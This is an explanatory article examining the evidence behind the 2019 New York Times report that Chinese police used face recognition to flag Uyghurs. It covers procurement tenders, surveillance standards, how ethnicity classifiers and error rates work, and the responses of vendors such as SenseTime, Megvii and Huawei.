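# The 2019 New York Times report on Chinese police using facial recognition to profile Uyghurs

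## What the Times reported in April 2019, and on what evidence

In April 2019 Paul Mozur, a technology reporter at The New York Times, reported that police in several Chinese cities were using face recognition software to pick out Uyghurs among the people passing their cameras. Uyghurs (the Times spelled the name "Uighurs") are a mostly Muslim Turkic people, about 11 million of whom live in China, most in the far western region of Xinjiang. The cities in Mozur's report were outside Xinjiang, some on the opposite side of the country. Police usually use face recognition to look for a particular person, but in these cities they were using it to look for members of an ethnic group.

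### Xinjiang before the report

The Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang on a mass scale since about 2017. In early 2019 news agencies generally put the number at up to one million, an estimate that a UN panel had cited. Beijing said the camps were vocational training centres. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), later assessed allegations it had received since late 2017. According to JusticeInfo's *Five key allegations in the UN's Xinjiang report*, the investigators found a "pattern of large-scale arbitrary detention", along with torture, sexual abuse and possible crimes against humanity, but did not call it genocide. China's mission in Geneva immediately issued a long rebuttal. Human Rights Watch went further than the UN in *China* (2026), calling the past decade of repression crimes against humanity.

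Much about surveillance in the region was already public when Mozur wrote. The South China Morning Post's *China said to be testing facial recognition system to monitor Muslim-dominated Xinjiang*, a Bloomberg story from January 2018, described a trial in Muslim villages where cameras alerted the authorities when targeted people went more than 300 metres beyond their home or workplace. Its source for the trial was one unnamed person familiar with the project. Residents also had to scan their faces to enter markets or buy fuel. EFF, a US digital rights group, listed compulsory DNA samples, voice samples, fingerprints and iris scans for everyone aged 12 to 65, plus an app that the authorities told mobile phone users to install. EFF also reasonably cautioned that outsiders often could not tell how much of this equipment worked and how much was "security theater".

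A leak in February 2019 partly settled that. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a face recognition company in Shenzhen. It held the names, employers and recent locations of more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang, according to *Exposed Chinese database shows depth of surveillance in Xinjiang* (2019), an Associated Press story published by Dawn. In one 24-hour period it collected about 6.7 million coordinates, or between two and three sightings per person. Some of the locations had labels such as "mosque", "hotel" and "police station". The database had been open to anyone since July 2018, Gevers told AFP in a story carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), and it was closed only after he warned the company. SenseNets gave no interviews and the Xinjiang government did not respond.

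The SenseNets records included each person's ethnicity, which appears to have been copied from official registers because it was stored with the national ID number and home address. Nothing in the accounts of the leak suggests that software had guessed ethnicity from a face, so the records are probably not an early example of what Mozur found. The system also tracked people regardless of ethnicity. By Gevers's count, 54.9% of the people in the database were Han Chinese, the national majority, and 28.3% were Uyghur. The leak did show that mass camera tracking was under way in Xinjiang and was carelessly run.

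### The findings

Mozur's report, published on 14 April 2019, is best known for a figure from Sanmenxia, a city on the Yellow River in central China. Over one month early that year, a system there "screened whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times", according to a Times passage quoted in The China Project's *'Automated racism'*. Police were also using the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province of Fujian. When the software classified someone as Uyghur, the system marked that person's information and made it searchable, so that police could review the person's past movements.

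From 2018 onward, almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had also sought facial recognition technology that could identify Uyghurs. Police in Shaanxi province wanted a camera system that "should support facial recognition to identify Uighur/non-Uighur attributes". Police in Yongzhou requested software that could "characterize and search whether or not someone is a Uighur", according to Gizmodo's *'Automated Racism'*. Mozur named four Chinese facial recognition companies as suppliers (Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk) and also mentioned the camera maker Hikvision.

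He added on Twitter that police were using face recognition to screen for drug users, the mentally ill and petitioners (people who take grievances to the authorities). That is presumably a different technique, because a face doesn't show whether someone has filed a petition, so the system has to compare faces with a list of known people. The Uyghur check guesses from a face whether someone is Uyghur, so it also works on people who aren't on any list.

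### What the 500,000 counts

The software guessed whether a face belonged to a Uyghur half a million times in a month, and that total includes every check regardless of the result. That is roughly 17,000 checks a day. A commuter who passed the same camera every morning and evening could account for sixty checks in a month, so the number of people checked was very likely smaller than half a million, but no one has published it.

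Some of the coverage got this wrong. Gizmodo wrote that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, "identified Uighur residents 500,000 times". But according to the same article, the database tag "rec_uygur", which marked that a camera had identified a Uyghur, was used 2,834 times.

If both numbers cover the same month, as they appear to, the software flagged about one check in 176, or 0.57%. The 2,834 flags are not a count of Uyghurs, because one person could trigger several and some will have been mistakes. Nobody outside the system knows its error rate, but when a group is rare, even a low rate can produce a large share of the flags. If the software wrongly flagged 0.57% of the non-Uyghurs it checked, it would have produced about 2,800 flags in half a million checks even if no Uyghurs had been in Sanmenxia. That is an extreme case and probably not what happened, but it shows that the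 log alone isn't enough to work out how many Uyghurs the police found.

Neither figure counts arrests, and none of the coverage reports how often a flag led an officer to stop or question someone. In more than 497,000 of the checks, the software classified the face as not Uyghur, a detail most headlines left out. The system had to examine everybody to find a small minority.

### How good the evidence was

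The Times spoke to five people "with direct knowledge of the systems" and reviewed databases that police used, government procurement documents and the companies' advertising, according to a passage quoted by The China Project.

The databases are the strongest evidence. They had a field called "rec_uygur" next to others called "rec_gender" and "rec_sunglasses", so someone had decided that the system should record whether a person was Uyghur. Entries that came with images are also good evidence that the software was working on real faces and was past the sales demonstration stage. A log of this sort doesn't show how accurate the software was or what officers did with the results.

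Procurement documents are strong evidence of intent. In the Shaanxi tender, the police wrote that they wanted to distinguish Uyghurs from non-Uyghurs, so the feature can't be explained as a vendor's sales pitch or an unused setting in a larger package. The "almost two dozen" departments asked for the technology, but some of them may have received nothing, or something that didn't work.

The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) describes stronger evidence, an awarded contract obtained by IPVM, a US trade publication on video surveillance. In December 2022, Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million contract for Hikvision equipment, and Uyghur detection was part of the "Standard Configuration" of one product. The contract shows that the county bought the feature, but still not that anyone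 there turned it on. It also supports Mozur's broader account, as do the 12 government projects requiring Uyghur detection that IPVM had found by January 2021, according to The Next Web (2021).

Researchers now search these papers on a much larger scale. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, describe a study by Mishel Kondi of the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US research group, that drew on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi searched the records for terms that the security services commonly use. Such a search would miss a department that asked for the same function in vaguer words. A count of tenders can therefore understate how many police forces wanted a technology, while still overstating how many had it.

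Company advertising is the weakest evidence that police used the technology, since a firm selling to them has an incentive to exaggerate what its software can do. But it does show that the firm offered a product. Hikvision later confirmed that it had once offered minority recognition, Biometric Update reported.

Insiders can explain what a database field means and whether anyone acts on it, which the documents don't show. But readers can't tell whether the five insiders worked for vendors or for the police, or whether they spoke independently of one another. This matters less for Sanmenxia, where a log supports the claim, and for Shaanxi, where a tender does. For Hangzhou, Wenzhou and Fujian, the summaries by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), Gizmodo and The China Project give no count and cite no particular document, so those claims may depend more on the insiders' word.

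### Whether it was the first known case

The report's most widely repeated claim was that Chinese police's use of facial recognition to profile Uyghurs was "the first known example of a government intentionally using artificial intelligence for racial profiling". According to Hong Kong Free Press, the Times attributed that judgement to experts. Whether it holds largely depends on how one reads "known", "government" and "intentionally", and there are at least two earlier cases to weigh against it.

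John Honovich's IPVM article "Hikvision's Minority Analytics" appeared on 8 May 2018, eleven months before the Times report. That date is given in a footnote by the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, and in Security Today's *AI, Racial Profiling Put Credibility at Risk* (2018), published the following month. A video from Hikvision's company summit in Hangzhou in March 2018 showed the software labelling a person on camera as an "ethnic minority". IPVM later noted that the 2018 material did not explicitly mention Uyghurs.

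So the technology was already known, at least to readers of the surveillance trade press, before Mozur wrote. Honovich's evidence was a video of a vendor demonstrating a feature. The video also referred to a trial of Hikvision cameras at Wutai Shan, a mountain sacred to Buddhists. That is closer to real use, but it is unclear whether the trial included the minority label. Honovich's article takes little away from the Times claim, which was about what a government did.

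The American case is harder to dismiss. Type Investigations (2018), reporting jointly with The Intercept, used confidential IBM documents to show that the company had developed video search software with footage from New York police cameras. By 2012 IBM was testing searches by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone, and that summer some of the department's counterterrorism officials had access to a version with all three. The police said they had told testers not to use the skin tone feature, to avoid any appearance of racial profiling, and had later turned down an upgrade that could search by ethnicity. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher on the project, thought this account misleading. He said IBM would not have explored the feature if the police had told the company they didn't want it. In 2017 IBM released a product with the tags "Asian", "Black" and "White".

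New York can say it never used the software, but the campus police at California State University, Northridge, did. A captain there confirmed that officers had filtered footage by clothing colour, hair colour and skin tone, and described how such features had helped detectives find two suspects in a sexual assault case. A public university's police force had deliberately used software that sorts people by skin colour, and this was published seven months before the Times report.

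Most people would probably not call the Northridge search racial profiling, or not in the same sense, because the detectives had a crime and were searching old footage for particular suspects. In Sanmenxia, the police had no crime to start from and were looking for anyone who was Uyghur. "First known" is wrong if it refers to any police use of AI to sort people by race. But none of the earlier public cases compared here involved a government running software on everyone who passed in order to pick out one ethnic group, so the claim holds in that narrower sense, which may well be what the experts meant.

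### The response

China's Ministry of Public Security did not respond to the Times's faxed request for comment. According to Hong Kong Free Press, Beijing at the time generally denied the accounts of mass detention and described the camps as part of a fight against Islamic extremism. State media similarly defended heavy surveillance in Xinjiang as necessary against terrorism. But this doesn't explain why police outside Xinjiang, in Sanmenxia or Fujian, would check every passing face for Uyghurs. Chinese officials seem to have been reluctant to explain it. IPVM observed in November 2019 that ethnicity detection was commonplace in China but that hardly anyone there openly mentioned or defended it.

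Observers abroad were alarmed. Jonathan Frankle, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the Times that this was "an urgent crisis we are slowly sleepwalking our way into". Times staff later became Pulitzer Prize finalists for their wider coverage of the repression in Xinjiang, but that recognition is little evidence that any single figure from Sanmenxia is accurate.

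## How police cameras sort faces by ethnicity

The "rec_uygur" tag in the police databases comes from attribute classification, in which software guesses a trait of a face, such as sex, glasses or ethnicity, without identifying the person. IPVM calls the version that looks for Uyghurs "Uyghur analytics". Vendors often market ethnicity detection as an extension of face recognition, but it takes separate work and a good deal of money, according to *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021). Conor Healy, IPVM's government director, wrote the report as expert evidence for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London.

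### From a camera to a label

A detection program searches video from a street camera for faces. Another program finds landmarks on each face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture to put those points in standard positions. Engineers call this alignment, and it keeps a tilted head from looking like a different face. A neural network (a program trained on examples) turns the aligned picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Similar faces get similar lists, although individual numbers need not correspond to simple features such as the width of a nose.

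A classifier takes those numbers and returns a score. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. To train the classifier, people mark each photograph in a large collection as Uyghur or not, and the program adjusts its weights until its scores agree with those marks as often as possible. Healy thinks a Uyghur detector would need thousands of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour, so a company is very unlikely to end up with one by accident.

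The software assigns a label when a face's score passes a cut-off. Software from Tiandy, a large Chinese camera company, labelled any face scoring above 50 out of 100 as an ethnic minority, according to IPVM's *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant*. A higher cut-off would wrongly flag fewer people from the majority and miss more people from minorities. The error rate therefore depends partly on the cut-off, which may not be clear from a single "accuracy" figure.

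The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of photographs, which may have little to do with ancestry. In *Do They All Look the Same?*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2016) trained networks on faces labelled as Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Their software was right 75% of the time, compared with 39% for people and 33% for chance. But the groups differed in traits such as fringes, smiling and bushy eyebrows, so the software may have been using hairstyles and how people pose as well as facial structure. Street footage is also harder to classify than posed photographs. *DeepEthnic* (2019), a paper on the same problem, warned that earlier methods with high scores might do worse on faces of varied pose, age and lighting. Networks have improved a lot since then, but nobody has published an independent test of the ones Chinese police use.

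Finally, the system stores the picture with its labels, the time and the camera's location. Officers can search those records later, or the system can send them an alert at once. Healy cites a December 2019 document from the camera maker Dahua that offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings". Dahua denies ever providing technology for ethnic identification to any customer.

### What face identification adds

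Face identification starts from a similar list of numbers but compares it with the lists for known faces, and reports a name if one of those lists is close enough. If police could reliably name everyone who walked past, they could look up each person's ethnicity in official records instead of guessing it. Classification is therefore probably most useful for people they can't name, such as a traveller from Xinjiang whose photograph isn't in the system of a county on the other side of China.

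By combining ethnicity labels with an identity database, police can go from a group to named individuals. An officer could search for everyone the cameras near a railway station had labelled Uyghur in the past week, run those faces through the database, and then pull up the other places where cameras had recorded each person. The *Weekly Brief*, a newsletter from the group Human Rights in China, describes a tracking platform that had recorded a woman 78 times at a single intersection and drawn up graphs of her associates, partly with data from privately owned devices such as ski lift cameras. That platform was following someone already known, but a classifier could help police find new people to follow.

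Classifying faces by ethnicity could also help police catch people who get around ID checks. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who was not Han, scanned her ID and looked into a camera at a shopping mall in 2019. An alarm sounded, and guards pulled her aside. She then remembered that she should have said she had forgotten her ID and acted like a wealthy Han student. That trick works on guards who rely on the card. It would be less useful against software that classifies faces, though the software might also have taken her for Han.

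### The 12 tenders and the 70% draft

In November 2019, seven months after the Times report, IPVM published a list of 12 government projects, all outside Xinjiang, whose documents required analytics to detect Uyghurs.

| Date | Place | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Gansu province | Provincial police |
| August 2018 | Nan'an district, Chongqing | City police and district bureau |
| September 2018 | Jinyun County, Zhejiang | County procurement centre |
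| December 2018 | Jingbian County, Shaanxi | County police |
| December 2018 | Chaoyang district, Beijing | District police |
| Online by April 2019 | Lankao County, Henan | Not stated |
| April 2019 | Huaiyuan County, Anhui | County police |
| June 2019 | Yongtai County, Fujian | County police |
| July 2019 | Zibo, Shandong | A branch of the city police |
| September 2019 | Suqian, Jiangsu | Unclear |
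| September 2019 | Yulin, Guangxi | Intermediate court |
| October 2019 | Qingdao, Shandong | City government, for an armed police unit |

The Suqian project was for the "intelligent transformation" of residential communities. According to Healy, its documents required software to analyse the faces of passers-by for age, ethnicity, gender and glasses, and for whether they were Uyghurs. The buyer is unclear. IPVM's list names the police of Jingbian County, which is in a different province, probably because someone copied the wrong line. In Yulin, the buyer was a court.

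Four of the projects were in Shaanxi, Fujian, Zhejiang and Henan, provinces that also appear in Mozur's report, which gives the report limited support. The Henan and Zhejiang projects were in Lankao and Jinyun, not in Sanmenxia, Hangzhou or Wenzhou, so their tenders don't confirm what he found in those cities. Jingbian's tender might be the Shaanxi document that the Times quoted, in which case it isn't separate evidence. At least five of the projects came after the Times story, so the bad publicity evidently did not deter every buyer.

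Like the tenders that the Times reviewed, IPVM's documents prove that there was demand for the technology, but not that a working system existed. They also do not show who was supplying the Uyghur analytics. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020, found local governments all over China on a surveillance "shopping spree", but with the coordination of the equipment "partial at best" and its efficacy uncertain.

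IPVM thought the demand came from the central government, because it had also found a 2017 draft of a Ministry of Public Security standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. Under "face attribute recognition", the draft listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" and required only 70% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. IPVM could not find a final version, and Healy later wrote that the ministry had never published one. The draft shows that someone writing rules for the ministry wanted the feature. Similar wording in later tenders makes central planning plausible, but local police could also have copied from one another or from a vendor's brochure.

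### The standards that IPVM published in 2021

In March 2021 IPVM published Chinese surveillance standards that were past the draft stage. Asher-Schapiro reports in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that the Ministry of Public Security and police departments in Henan, Xinjiang and Shenzhen drew them up. They set out how camera systems should sort people by dozens of characteristics, from eyebrow size to skin colour and ethnicity. One regional standard called for a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person was to belong to a particular ethnic group, which it did not name. Healy attributes this standard to Xinjiang, but the standard number he gives is from Shenzhen.

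Surveillance companies helped write some of these documents. Biometric Update's *China’s controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that IPVM named the camera makers Uniview, Dahua and Hikvision as co-authors of GA/T 1400.3, a 2017 national standard that includes a code for ethnicity. Yitu, one of the four vendors in Mozur's report, co-wrote GA/T 1756, a face recognition standard due to take effect in May 2021 that classifies skin as white, black, yellow, brown or other. Dahua replied that it had no part in the database section that mentions ethnic groups, a narrower claim than having no part in the standard at all.

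Beijing, Shanghai, Guizhou, Shaanxi and Hubei were among the places that had adopted the standards. Asher-Schapiro reports that a November 2020 tender for a small "smart" housing project in Beijing required cameras that met a standard allowing residents and visitors to be sorted by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle. The standards officially list ethnicity detection as "recommended", but Healy quotes a company that supplies copies of them as advising that "recommended" be treated as mandatory.

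All of this is less direct than the 2017 draft. The police standards refer to China's 56 official ethnic groups and do not single out Uyghurs, as IPVM acknowledged in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *China Pushing Explicitly-Biased Facial Recognition Standards*. To show what the ethnicity code meant in practice, IPVM cited an explainer from Bresee, a face recognition company with the same parent as Uniview. The explainer listed the groups as Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han, according to IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation*.

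A standard that includes a field for ethnicity also doesn't show how police fill it in. They can copy the entry from an identity register, as someone apparently did in the SenseNets database, which requires no classifier. Greg Walton, who studies live police databases at the Canadian think tank SecDev, told Asher-Schapiro that many already had fields for race and skin colour but that these were not always filled in. He thought the standards showed the government's "aspirations". The tenders are better evidence than the standards for the use of face classification in particular.

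### What an error rate does to a rare group

Suppose, for illustration, that cameras make 500,000 checks in a month, about as many as in Sanmenxia, and that 1 check in 1,000 is of a Uyghur. That makes 500 checks of Uyghurs and 499,500 of everyone else. Suppose also that the software is equally accurate for both groups.

At the 70% accuracy in the draft, the software correctly flags 350 of the 500 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 30% of everyone else, or 149,850 checks, so about one flag in 430 is correct. At 99% accuracy, it makes 495 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so about one in 11 is correct. IPVM found a Hikvision camera advertised as at least 90% accurate. In this example, 90% accuracy would give 450 correct flags and 49,950 false ones.

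In general, if *p* is the share of checks that are of Uyghurs and *a* is the accuracy, the share of flags that are correct is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the accuracy has to reach 99.9% before even half the flags are correct.

The real system in Sanmenxia can't have worked like the 70% case, which would have produced about 150,000 flags, because the log had only 2,834. If the two Sanmenxia figures cover the same month and few of the people passing were Uyghurs, the software correctly left at least 99.4% of non-Uyghurs unflagged. That percentage doesn't measure how many Uyghurs the software missed, since software that never flagged anyone would score 100%.

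A system with so many false alarms can still do a lot of harm, because false and correct flags have very different consequences. A Han commuter whom the software mistakes for a Uyghur can show an identity card, which states the holder's ethnicity, and will probably walk on after a few minutes, but a Uyghur's card confirms the flag. The false alarms therefore take up some police time, but an identity check clears most of them.

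Even an inaccurate filter saves police a lot of work. At 99% accuracy, they have to review 5,490 pictures instead of 500,000, or about 180 a day, and those pictures include 495 of the 500 Uyghur sightings. At 70%, they have about 5,000 a day, which is too many for a small police station to review, but another program could compare those faces with an identity database. People also pass the same cameras repeatedly, so someone the software misses one day may be flagged the next. The errors probably aren't spread evenly, because someone whose features resemble those the software classifies as Uyghur is likely to be flagged repeatedly, whatever their ethnicity.

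A more accurate system would avoid flagging most of the people now flagged by mistake, but it would also be better at finding Uyghurs who have done nothing wrong.

### Whether police still buy it

Police in China are still buying face recognition. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in the study's four regions and were acquiring biometric technology that uses AI. It is harder to show that they are still buying ethnic classification. The best evidence is a phrase that Tatlow and Feng quote from the procurement language in the study: "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". This sounds very much like a classifier connected to an alert, and "non-Han" would include Tibetans and Mongols as well as Uyghurs. But Tatlow and Feng don't say which tender the phrase came from or give its date,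 and the records run from December 2013 to January 2026, so it could be recent or more than a decade old.

The study's method also limits its evidence about ethnicity, because it counts contracts for digital surveillance in general. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that Kondi's team filtered the records with 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged any contract that contained at least two. In Xinjiang, this produced 368 contracts, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer. The team also warns that the government may not publish its most sensitive contracts, and the study does not cover the eastern and central provinces where Mozur found Uyghur analytics.

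For those provinces, the latest firm evidence appears to be a signed 85-page Hikvision contract in Hainan from December 2022, reported in Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance*. Police may also have found other ways to profile Uyghurs. In January 2022, the counter-terrorism department of the Hangzhou police put out a tender for an intelligence system costing about $85,000. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* describes a system built on "big data", which can find Uyghur students in existing records without inferring anything from their faces. Fewer tenders for Uyghur analytics would therefore not necessarily mean less profiling. Police probably still buy ethnic classification, but no contract dated 2025 or 2026 has come to light to prove it.

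### Whether China's rules bind the police

China has had national rules on face recognition since 1 June 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) took effect. The rules contain no express exemption for the police. Anyone using the technology must have a specific purpose and "sufficient necessity", tell people about it and assess the impact on them beforehand. Face recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. Organisations that store face data on at least 100,000 people must register with the authorities.

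On paper, at least some of these duties seem to apply to police. But several, including the duty to inform people and the limit on how long to keep their data, don't apply where another law or regulation provides otherwise. Police would also cite "public security" to justify almost any camera. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator, and police help enforce them, so a Uyghur who objected to a police camera could end up complaining to the police.

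The rules also never mention ethnicity, and they may not cover ethnic classification. They define face recognition as technology that uses facial information "to distinguish an individual's identity", and the law firm Hunton reads the scope the same way in *China releases new rules regarding the use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Software that labels a passer-by as Uyghur without identifying them arguably falls outside that definition, but running the same face through an identity database would fall within it. The rules also exempt research and algorithm training, so a company could apparently train a new Uyghur classifier on people's faces without meeting any of these requirements.

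## What the vendors built and how they answered

Documents released since Mozur's report support it much better for some of the companies he named than for others. Megvii's software passed a test of a "Uyghur alert", SenseTime described a search for Uyghurs in a patent application, and Hikvision advertised a camera that detected them. There is little evidence about Yitu and CloudWalk beyond Mozur's own reporting. The China Project's summary, published the day his story ran in print, includes no reply from any of the five companies, though some may have replied elsewhere. It also includes the news that SenseTime had just sold a policing business in Xinjiang.

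### SenseTime

In November 2017 SenseTime set up Tangli Technology, a "smart policing" company, with Leon, a major supplier of surveillance technology in Xinjiang. By mid-April 2019 SenseTime had sold its 51% stake to Leon. The Financial Times, quoted by The China Project, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had opted out of operations in the region. News of the sale came out at almost the same time as Mozur's story. Selling a majority stake usually takes longer than a day, so SenseTime had probably decided to leave before the story ran, though it may have known that The New York Times was asking questions.

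Tangli continued operating without SenseTime. Leon said Tangli would keep to its strategy and that its research team had mastered the key technologies. SenseTime no longer owned a police contractor in Xinjiang, but any know-how it had passed on remained in the region.

SenseTime had left a similar business in 2018, when it sold its 49% stake in SenseNets, the company whose Xinjiang database later leaked. A spokesperson attributed the sale to "business considerations" (Hawkins, 2020, *Banned, But Not Broken*).

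After the US government put SenseTime on a trade blacklist in October 2019, the company replied that it was "deeply disappointed", that it obeyed the law wherever it worked and that it was developing a code of ethics for AI (SenseTime, 2019). It did not mention Uyghurs or Xinjiang in that statement. By May 2020 it had told Hawkins that its technology "has never been applied for any unethical practices" and had denied doing business with the security forces in Xinjiang.

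SenseTime could not credibly promise "never". Its chief executive, Xu Li, had told Bloomberg in September 2019 that police used its technology after buying it through third parties. A supplier that sells through resellers may not know which police forces have its software, and if it doesn't know, it can't vouch for how they use it.

The company has also said that it does "not have any business in" Xinjiang and isn't aware of anyone using its technology there, according to Quartz's *China's new data laws are a risk factor in SenseTime's IPO filing*. But its share prospectus disclosed past customers in the region. KrASIA's *Chinese AI group SenseTime postpones IPO following US sanctions* reports that these sales peaked at 0.6% of revenue in 2019 and that there were none in the first half of 2021. SenseTime's total revenue in 2019 was about 3 billion yuan, based on figures in *Risk Factors*,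 a chapter of the prospectus, so its Xinjiang sales came to roughly 18 million yuan, or $2.6 million. The buyers may have been schools or shops. The denial could have been true by August 2021, when Quartz printed it, but the disclosed sales are harder to reconcile with SenseTime's 2020 statement to Hawkins that its technology had not been used in Xinjiang.

SenseTime's patent application is more damaging. The company filed it in July 2019, three months after the Times report and the Tangli sale. According to Healy, it describes sorting people into "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown" and gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". IPVM made the application public in January 2021. The Next Web's *Surveillance group exposes disturbing Huawei patent for AI-powered Uighur detection* (2021) reports that SenseTime called it "regrettable"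 and promised to "update" it at the next opportunity.

A patent application doesn't prove that a product exists, since companies often try to claim more than they have built. But SenseTime's application used finding a bearded Uyghur as an example of what the invention was for. The company called this "regrettable", which is not a denial that the software could do it. The U.S. Treasury cited SenseTime's patent applications when it blacklisted the company in December 2021. In its *Company Statement* (2021), SenseTime called the accusations "unfounded" and regretted being caught in "geopolitical tension", but did not mention the patents. No public document shows SenseTime delivering Uyghur analytics to a police force, so Mozur's reporting is still the main evidence for that claim.

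### Megvii and the "Uyghur alert"

The evidence against Megvii includes a confidential report on a test it ran with Huawei, China's biggest technology company. The report is dated 8 January 2018, fifteen months before the Times report. Huawei provided the servers, cameras and cloud platform, and Megvii provided the face recognition software. Companies run such "interoperability" tests to check that their products work together, often before selling them as a package. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reports that the test covered dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system. The software passed on one of these, "Uyghur alert", and also on determining "ethnicity" as part of "face attribute analysis".

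IPVM found the report through a Google search, on Huawei's own website. Huawei deleted it soon after IPVM asked for comment.

The pass is strong evidence that the function existed and that both companies knew about it. The ethnicity result suggests that the alert relied on attribute classification, as in Mozur's report, rather than a list of known Uyghurs. Because the testers counted the alert among the "basic functions", it was probably part of Megvii's standard product rather than a special order for one customer.

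But the test is weak evidence of how well the alert worked. "Passed" could mean that the software correctly sorted thousands of faces, or only that an alert appeared on a screen when it was supposed to. The report also doesn't mention where anyone had installed the software, so it doesn't show that police ever received an alert from it.

Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" and that the system "has not seen real-world application". Nobody outside Huawei and Megvii can check this. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition package, with a note that the two companies had completed a joint interoperability test. IPVM couldn't establish whether this was the same test. If it was, the software was on sale, though perhaps with the alert removed.

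A week later Huawei went further, saying that it does not "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group" and promising to investigate. Tommy Zwicky, the head of communications at Huawei Denmark, resigned over the story, telling a journalist that he couldn't explain it. The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei.

Megvii told IPVM that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but wouldn't discuss the test report on the record. Asher-Schapiro reports in *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs* that in January 2021 the company claimed more broadly that it "has not developed" any "solutions" for labelling people by race or ethnicity, and promised never to make or sell them. The test report contradicts "has not developed", unless Megvii doesn't count a function inside a larger product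 as a "solution". The test report dates from 2018, so it can't show whether the promise about the future is sincere.

Megvii has also pointed to the ethics code it adopted in mid-2019. Its prospectus for a failed share listing that year named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of its AI ethics committee. Lagarrigue told IPVM that he had declined the invitation and never joined.

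### The patents of January 2021

Megvii made its claim about labelling in response to IPVM's patent research. In a June 2019 application, Megvii described a system that classified people as "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown" and could connect directly to face recognition that the police had already built, according to Healy. Megvii said that the wording of one filing could be misunderstood and that it would withdraw that filing. It told IPVM that another filing that mentioned Uyghurs was older than the ethics code, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*.

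SenseTime used the same list of categories a month later. The list is awkward, since a Han person is also a "non-Uyghur", so two rivals are unlikely to have come up with it independently. They may both have taken it from a police specification. According to Biometric Update, Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the BBC that tracking ethnicity had become a technical requirement for the Ministry of Public Security's video networks. Charles Rollet, an IPVM researcher, thought that any Chinese company building face recognition for the police would have Uyghur detection.

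The other filings fit that explanation. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, applied in July 2018 to patent a system that could label pedestrians as Han or Uyghur. Huawei said identifying race "was never part of the research and development project" and asked the patent office for permission to delete the reference. Two smaller face recognition companies, Intellifusion and SensingTech, also described picking out Uyghurs. The e-commerce company Alibaba and the search company Baidu mentioned ethnicity without naming a group. Each company said the references did not reflect the technology's intended use. One company might well have included such a phrase by accident, but it is less plausible that so many did.

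### The accusation that failed

In June 2019 Human Rights Watch corrected a report that had linked Megvii to a police app in Xinjiang. The report, published in May, said the app contained code from Face++, Megvii's face recognition software. The app was part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that gathers data about people and flags those it rates as potentially threatening. The Face++ code in the app was "inoperable", and Megvii "seems not to have collaborated" in developing it, according to Dai in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*.

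Developers can leave another firm's unused code in an app without that firm's involvement, but Human Rights Watch's mistake was understandable because the code looks like proof that the firm helped build the app. The same objection doesn't quite apply to the Huawei test, because the testers ran the alert and recorded that it worked. Still, the test report doesn't show that police were using Megvii's alert, and claiming that it does would repeat the kind of inference that Human Rights Watch had to retract.

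### Yitu and CloudWalk

Public documents contain very little about Uyghur analytics from Yitu or CloudWalk. Neither company is among the eleven covered in Healy's evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, or among those whose patents made news in January 2021. The China Project's summary and the coverage of the patents include no reply from either company to the profiling allegation, though one may exist, perhaps in Chinese.

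Police across China use Yitu's Dragonfly Eye software to identify people and vehicles, and the company helped write a police standard that classifies skin colour. But Dragonfly Eye is advertised for face identification, and the standard doesn't mention Uyghurs. CloudWalk supplies face recognition to the Bank of China and in 2018 agreed to build a national face database for Zimbabwe. The Zimbabwe agreement shows that CloudWalk was willing to work on mass surveillance, but not that it sorted faces by ethnicity.

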